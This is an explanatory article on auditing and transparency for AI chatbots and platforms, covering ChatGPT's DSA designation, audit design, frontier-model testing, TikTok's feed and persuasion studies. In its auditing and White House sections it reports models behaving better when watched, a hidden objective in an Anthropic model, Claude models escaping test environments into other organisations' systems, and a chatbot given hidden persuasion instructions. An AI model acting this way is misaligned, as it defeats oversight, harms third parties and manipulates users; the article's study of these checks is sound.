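On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. Providers count their own users, and the Commission publishes the figures without endorsing their methods.

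Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label might have suited OpenAI. Platforms have some protection from liability because their users supply the content, and calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content.

The designation requires a company to assess its risks and undergo an audit every year, take measures to reduce those risks, keep a public database of advertisements, and give researchers access to data. OpenAI will also have to assess its advertising, since it began showing ads to European users in August. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because the DSA lists harm to media pluralism among the risks.

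News reports give different start dates for these duties. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land gives the end of December, and Vermeulen and Lemoine give January 2027. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives both four months and the end of November, which is only three months after the designation. A reposted copy of the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives "four months, i.e. by January 2027", which fits the calendar and the DSA's rule that the four months run from the day the Commission notifies the company. The November date may come from an earlier version of the notice. The Commission seems to have corrected the notice at least once, since PPC Land read a version that put Reddit under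 the Irish regulator, while the reposted copy names the Dutch one.

The public will probably have to wait until well after January to read the risk assessment, because companies don't have to publish it until after the audit. The first services were designated in April 2023 and published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's would appear around March 2028, unless OpenAI chooses to publish it sooner.

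It is still unclear whether the DSA covers ordinary chat. Stan, citing Politico, says that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine see more room to include chat. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't seem to have separated its functions, and a company must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include chat. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. The law treats a chatbot built into a social network differently. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social media service, as Grok is.

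The broader reading makes more practical sense. The same model writes the answer with or without search, and ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search, so one conversation can switch between the two several times without the user noticing. The risk to users' mental health, which OpenAI has to assess, also arises mainly in long personal conversations that involve no search, so an assessment limited to search would miss most of that risk. But the Commission hasn't confirmed this reading, and OpenAI could challenge it in court.

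### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can read a company's paperwork, query the running system, or get internal access to the data, the model weights and the staff's account of events. Each kind of access lets the auditor check some claims but not others.

| Claim | From documents | By querying the system | From inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We assess risks before every big launch" | A dated report exists | Nothing | Whether staff finished the report before the decision or wrote it afterwards |
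| "Our chatbot refuses to help with self-harm" | The policy exists | How it answers the prompts tried | How it answered real users |
| "We don't train on private messages" | The policy exists | Very little | What the training data contains |
| "The model couldn't help to build a weapon" | Which tests the company ran | How it behaves with its safeguards on | What it can do without them |

Querying is the cheapest way to catch a false claim about a system's behaviour, but finding rare failures takes many queries. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An auditor would therefore need about 30,000 conversations about suicide without a single failure to support a claim that a chatbot gives harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such conversations. OpenAI estimates that more than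 a million people a week have conversations with signs of suicidal planning. If each had one conversation, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 failures a week.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model treats them the same way, but models may behave better when a conversation looks like a test. The auditor also has to test the version that the company releases. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta had released ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

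Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that only querying a model is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor with access to the weights can also look for the causes of a behaviour, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. The search for a hidden objective in one of Anthropic's models is good evidence for this, since only the teams with inside access succeeded. But weights can't show why managers approved a release, so an auditor also needs internal messages and staff who can speak without risking their jobs.

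### How a DSA audit works

On paper, the DSA gives auditors a strong right of access. Each very large platform or search engine must pay an auditing organisation to audit it once a year. It must give the auditors the data they need, let them onto its premises and answer their questions. The auditors decide how to test compliance with each duty, perhaps by interviewing staff, sampling users' complaints to see how the platform handled them, or running tests on the recommender. They then rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. They have to reach "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

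If any rating isn't fully positive, the company has a month to write down what it will do about the auditors' recommendations, or why it won't follow them. It must publish the audit, its response and the risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential passages.

Pornhub's latest audit shows the strengths and limits of this process. In its 2026 risk assessment, the site again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. *EU Group Says Porn VLOPs Fall Short in Risk Assessments* (McGrady, 2026) describes a civil society report that also found fault with the assessments of the three largest pornography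 sites.

The auditor can't order Pornhub to change anything, and Pornhub's position was the same a year after the first negative rating. Only the Commission can impose a fine. By November, Pornhub and other large pornography sites were negotiating with the Commission to avoid larger fines, according to Urfi (2026) in *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*. The possibility of a fine seems to have influenced them more than the audits did, though an audit gives the Commission documented findings to start from.

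Critics object that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes a verdict can hire someone else. The DSA has some safeguards, though none stops a company from looking for a more lenient firm. Auditors must not have advised the company on the matters being audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. They can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and their fee can't depend on the result.

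FTI twice gave a paying client a negative rating, which is evidence against the most cynical view. But this was an easy case, because the Commission's guidelines recommend age verification for pornography sites and anyone can see whether a site asks for it. An auditor who approved Pornhub would have looked foolish. A fault that only the auditor and the company know about would be a harder test of independence, as would a duty with no clear standard. For example, the DSA requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two honest auditors could disagree about whether the measures for a recommender used by teenagers meet that description.

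### Outside tests of frontier models

Developers of the most advanced AI models already let some outsiders test those models, mostly by voluntary agreement. Government institutes in Britain and the United States examine some models before release, and so do non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The test was useful partly because the institute designed it, so Anthropic couldn't choose one that would make the model look impressive or harmless.

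Some testers have had access to more than the finished product. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute details of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models without the usual refusals. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them. With only the public chatbot, testers would have spent much of their time guessing which safeguard had stopped them.

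Outside testers still have to take some of what companies tell them on trust, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, but training can make written reasoning less informative, so it also asked OpenAI how the model had been trained. OpenAI answered, but METR couldn't check the answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before it was published. Later that year, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument, and it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. This review was closer to an audit because METR checked a specific written claim against evidence the public couldn't see.

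The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for such audits in January 2026. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange. The highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty, even if a company were trying to deceive them. A common scale would stop companies from using the word "audited" for both a week of queries and a full inspection.

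### The White House deadlines

In the United States, the latest promises come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone. The accord had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

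| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

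The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Recent accidents explain the concern. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. An auditor with access to the companies' logs could check for others, while outsiders can count only those that companies or victims report.

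The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and don't mention publishing their findings. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards to audit against. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could confirm that it fully complies with weak rules. Donald Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, so the administration doesn't seem to intend the auditors as a substitute for a regulator. Still, the accord adds something to SB 53, which requires companies to disclose what role outside evaluators played but doesn't require them to hire any.

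### What independence would require

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories began to pollute less.

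The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than a recommender, because a second person can measure the same chimney's emissions, while no instrument can measure whether a platform has done enough about polarisation. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that professional reputation alone keeps auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them.

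The most direct change for AI companies and platforms would be for a regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. The EU already charges very large services an annual fee for their supervision, so it wouldn't need a new mechanism. METR avoids part of the problem by not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. But a company can still refuse it access next time. An auditor needs a legal right of access to the relevant data, models and staff, so that its access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with the company.

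Auditors must also be able to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. The company could ask to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and a regulator could settle disputes about particular passages. Someone other than the company should write, or at least approve, the standard before the audit starts.

Repeated measurements were an important part of the Gujarat design, and an AI regulator could copy them by having a second team redo a random sample of each auditor's tests. The regulator could then publish how often the results differ. This would work well for questions such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or how many age checks a child can pass. When an auditor judges whether a risk is acceptable, the second team could at least check whether the evidence supports the auditor's reasons.

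The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix than the rules. Many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them, have worked there before, or want to. Banning all of them would leave few competent auditors, so a sensible rule would resemble the DSA's 12-month limits and also cover individuals. It would exclude auditors who own shares in the company or recently worked there, and it would bar the company from offering them a job for some time after the audit.

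## Does transparency make these systems safer?

An honest audit can establish that a feed harms some of its users, but it protects nobody until someone acts on it. The usual case for transparency takes that for granted. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. What the company discloses is true, and relevant to the harm.
2. Someone can understand it.
3. That person or body can impose a cost on the company or choose an alternative.
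4. The company can then change the system in a way that reduces the harm.

All four hold fairly well when a platform removes a user's post. The DSA requires the platform to give a reason, and the user knows what the post contained, can appeal, and gets the post back if the appeal succeeds. According to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and almost 50 million of those challenges (30%) succeeded. Harm from a feed is a harder case because it can build up over thousands of videos, leaving the user with nothing in particular to appeal.

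### Buttons that may have done nothing

TikTok provides the best-documented case for testing whether users can believe what a platform tells them. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes claims from a state lawsuit that became public on 7 October. New York alleges that TikTok picked thousands of users, including children, who had tried to turn on safety features such as "Algo Refresh", which resets a feed, and gave them versions that didn't work. TikTok disputes the allegations, according to *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026). If the allegations are true, a clear and well-placed explanation of the button would have misled those users further, and outside researchers who tried the feature on a few accounts could easily have got the working version.

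In a second case, Bloomberg obtained TikTok's internal review of the account of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent that kind of repetition, but it withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users that included the boy. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the group at 15 million people in the United States and says its purpose was to measure engagement.

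These records show how a general statement can mislead, though they can't show that the videos caused his death. The statement "We break up runs of similar videos" would have been true for nine users in ten, but not for him. Researchers have good reason to want experiments with control groups, but this one included minors, and TikTok seems to have been interested in how much the protection would hurt its business.

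A disclosure can also be true but irrelevant to the risk it is supposed to address. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment under the DSA. In the assessment, TikTok accepted that videos that break no rules can harm people who watch many of them, and it rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that spaces out similar videos. But TikTok's evidence for the rating included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a teenager still gets a fifth dieting video in a row. A relevant measure would have been the share of teenagers' accounts that received, say, more than 20 such videos in any 100.

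### The evidence for a rabbit hole

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to properly assess a risk from its "For You" feed and failing to reduce it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network.

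The Commission based the finding on TikTok's internal documents and data and on an analysis of about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose legal videos that followed TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". They also tested TikTok's remedies and found that dispersion didn't diversify the feed enough, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "Not Interested" stopped working after a while. That last result agrees with the relapses Kaplan and colleagues found when their test accounts started watching a topic again.

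Understanding the system took a regulator with legal powers, outside experts and two and a half years of building tools. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which counts against the view that publishing the ranking code is the most important part of transparency. The investigators needed long sequences of recommendations and the company's internal papers. Users can't get those papers, or the recommendations shown to other accounts.

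The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can't yet judge how often rabbit holes form or how much harm they do. In the public documents, the evidence that TikTok's feed repeats sensitive content is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the damage to users' health.

### Would the changes help?

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists the changes the Commission has in mind: rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The demand about viewing time goes furthest. An invented feed shows why it matters. The feed scores each video by the share of it that the user will probably watch, minus the probability that the user will press "Not Interested":

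| | Share watched | P("Not Interested") | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting video | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Cooking video | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

The dieting video ranks above the cooking video because the formula includes viewing time, even though the user is 15 times as likely to reject the dieting video. If the formula were published, this user could learn exactly why the dieting videos keep coming, but could stop them only by no longer looking at them, which the user finds hard.

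It's less clear that the change would be enough in a real feed. Likes and searches narrow a feed too, and someone with an eating disorder may like dieting videos, search for them and ask for more. The Berlin-based Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people also like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting to see more like it. If it ignored viewing time, TikTok would have little information about people who only watch, and might show them whatever is popular. Nobody outside TikTok can say what the net effect would be, so the demand for regular testing may matter more than the ban on any one signal.

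A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort the platform's architecture. The spokesperson also said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. Kaplan and colleagues' tests partly support the claim about control, because "Not Interested" worked for accounts that kept using it.

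### Five findings and no fine

Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains that this was the fifth preliminary finding in proceedings opened in February 2024, and that TikTok has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

| Subject | Preliminary finding | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising database | May 2025 | Binding commitments |
| Researchers' access to public data | October 2025 | No final decision |
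| Addictive design | February 2026 | No final decision |
| Protection of minors | July 2026 | No final decision |
| Rabbit holes | November 2026 | No final decision |

The complaint is largely fair. The one dispute the Commission has settled was about a database, which is easy to specify and check, while the feed itself hasn't had to change. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 without issuing a preliminary finding. Users remain exposed in the meantime, although the DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures when there is a risk of serious harm. In the Commission's defence, a company has a right to answer the evidence, and a court would more easily overturn a rushed decision.

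In other DSA cases, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July over illegal products and accepted X's plan to repair its advertising database and researchers' access, according to Chapman (2026) in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*. But Chapman, who works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, doubts that fines alone change designs, because large technology companies have paid them for a decade without fundamentally changing their business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in about $1.3 billion a day, so a fine the size of AliExpress's would cost it roughly half a day's revenue. The maximum fine for TikTok is much larger, up to about €10 billion by the Zentrum's estimate, and could persuade the company to change its design if it believed that the Commission would impose it.

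### How much does hidden steering do?

Many calls for transparency assume that a system is most dangerous when it influences people without their knowledge. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this assumption for chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. The second got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

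| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to make its argument. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered an argument, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions to the app. When it did argue, it used a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Adjusting for the people who never encountered an argument raises the estimate only to 0.068 standard deviations.

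The comparison slightly favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect right after the conversation, while many people in the hidden group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. Among those in the hidden group who had an opening for an argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the 0.36 for open persuasion. A company could also go further than these researchers by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. However, the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive one.

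Covert instructions to a chatbot have to show up in what it writes, so outside audits can detect a new slant, and a stronger slant would be easier to detect. Users also rated the chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade them as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it.

The result for the open conversation is more discouraging. People rated that chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn, but it still moved them by 21 points. Velez and colleagues didn't test a warning, but a notice such as "this chatbot may try to persuade you" would probably have added little. Similarly, labelling arguments as AI-written made no difference to their effect in the Stanford experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found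 AI persuasive. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Making chatbots more accurate is probably a better goal than making them less secretive. The London School of Economics describes three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Chatbots persuaded best when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but they tended to become less accurate as they did so. Even a reader who knows that a chatbot is arguing a case can't check thirty claims in ten minutes.

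The small effect of hidden argument may not carry over to other kinds of steering. A feed orders everything its user sees, so its influence doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranked feed shifted opinions more than three times as much as the hidden chatbot did, though the people and the questions were different. A chatbot that quietly favoured a partner's products would also have a chance to steer users whenever they asked what to buy.

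### The sceptical case

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the best-known critique of transparency as a safeguard, lists ten limits of that ideal. Several bear directly on the four premises. Disclosure does little if nobody has the power to act on it, and people who see wrongdoing continue in full view may become cynical. A company can hide important information in a mass of irrelevant material. People can look inside a system without understanding it, particularly when it keeps changing. Disclosure also tends to leave individuals to find the information, interpret it and protect themselves. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions than look inside the code.

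Much of this applies to TikTok, which published a risk assessment that identified the problem but kept running its feed as before. The officials who made the case didn't need to see the algorithm to do so.

Evidence from older disclosure rules is mixed. In 2003 Jin and Leslie reported that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and the finding became a standard argument for simple public ratings. In 2019 Ho and colleagues showed that the finding didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and admissions afterwards fell as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading as in Los Angeles.

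Disclosure can also make things worse. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, hospitals and surgeons responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that sicker patients fared worse as a result. A platform that had to publish its teenagers' exposure to dieting videos might similarly improve its figures by reclassifying the videos. In a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. A "sponsored" label may therefore not be enough to make a chatbot's shopping advice safe.

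The most encouraging case is drinking water. From 1998, US water suppliers had to report their violations to customers every year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that these rules cut violations at the larger ones by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Customers couldn't switch suppliers, so the pressure must have come from somewhere else, such as embarrassment or local politics. But the reports compared each supplier with an existing legal limit, and managers knew how to fix the problem, whereas there is no agreed limit on how many dieting videos a feed can show.

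### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of transparency can answer that most of these objections concern disclosure to the public. A regulator has staff, experts and the power to fine, which a teenager reading a settings page does not. The TikTok case supports the view that a regulator can understand what is disclosed. It gives less support to the view that a regulator can force changes, since after almost three years the Commission hasn't imposed any change to the feed.

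They can also answer that critics overlook some effects of disclosure. A company may fix a problem before it has to report it, as some of the water suppliers probably did. An investigation's findings can also change the law, even if the company under investigation changes nothing. Officials told reporters that the TikTok inquiry directly inspired a provision in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. The provision would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

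A serious objection to transparency rules is that they can take the place of stronger ones, because disclosure is the easiest thing for legislators to demand and for companies to offer. Whether this happens is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what law would have passed without the disclosure requirement. The DSA is somewhat reassuring because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as assess them.

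### Harms that disclosure can't reach

Disclosure works best when the person at risk can see the harm and has an alternative they would choose. If either condition fails, someone else has to change the product or the rules.

| Harm | What disclosure can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A platform wrongly removes a post | Lets the user appeal | A duty to hear appeals |
| A chatbot secretly favours a partner's products | Lets testers expose it and users switch | A prohibition, if users have nowhere to go |
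| A feed keeps repeating dieting videos | Lets a regulator find the pattern | A design change |
| Safer settings exist but few people use them | Very little | A safer default |
| A chatbot persuades openly with false claims | Very little | Checks on accuracy, or limits on such use |

Defaults matter because most people never change them. Chapman asks for safer defaults and for measurable targets for the tools that users have to operate themselves, such as how many people find the tools and whether their feeds then change.

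A prohibition makes more sense when the people at risk can't reasonably protect themselves, as with children, or when the harmful feature earns more than any likely fine. But it still requires transparency. The reported wording of the KIDS Act bans relying "solely" on engagement signals. A platform could add one explicit preference with a tiny weight and argue that it complied. Only a regulator who could see the weights and test the feed could show that the preference made no difference.
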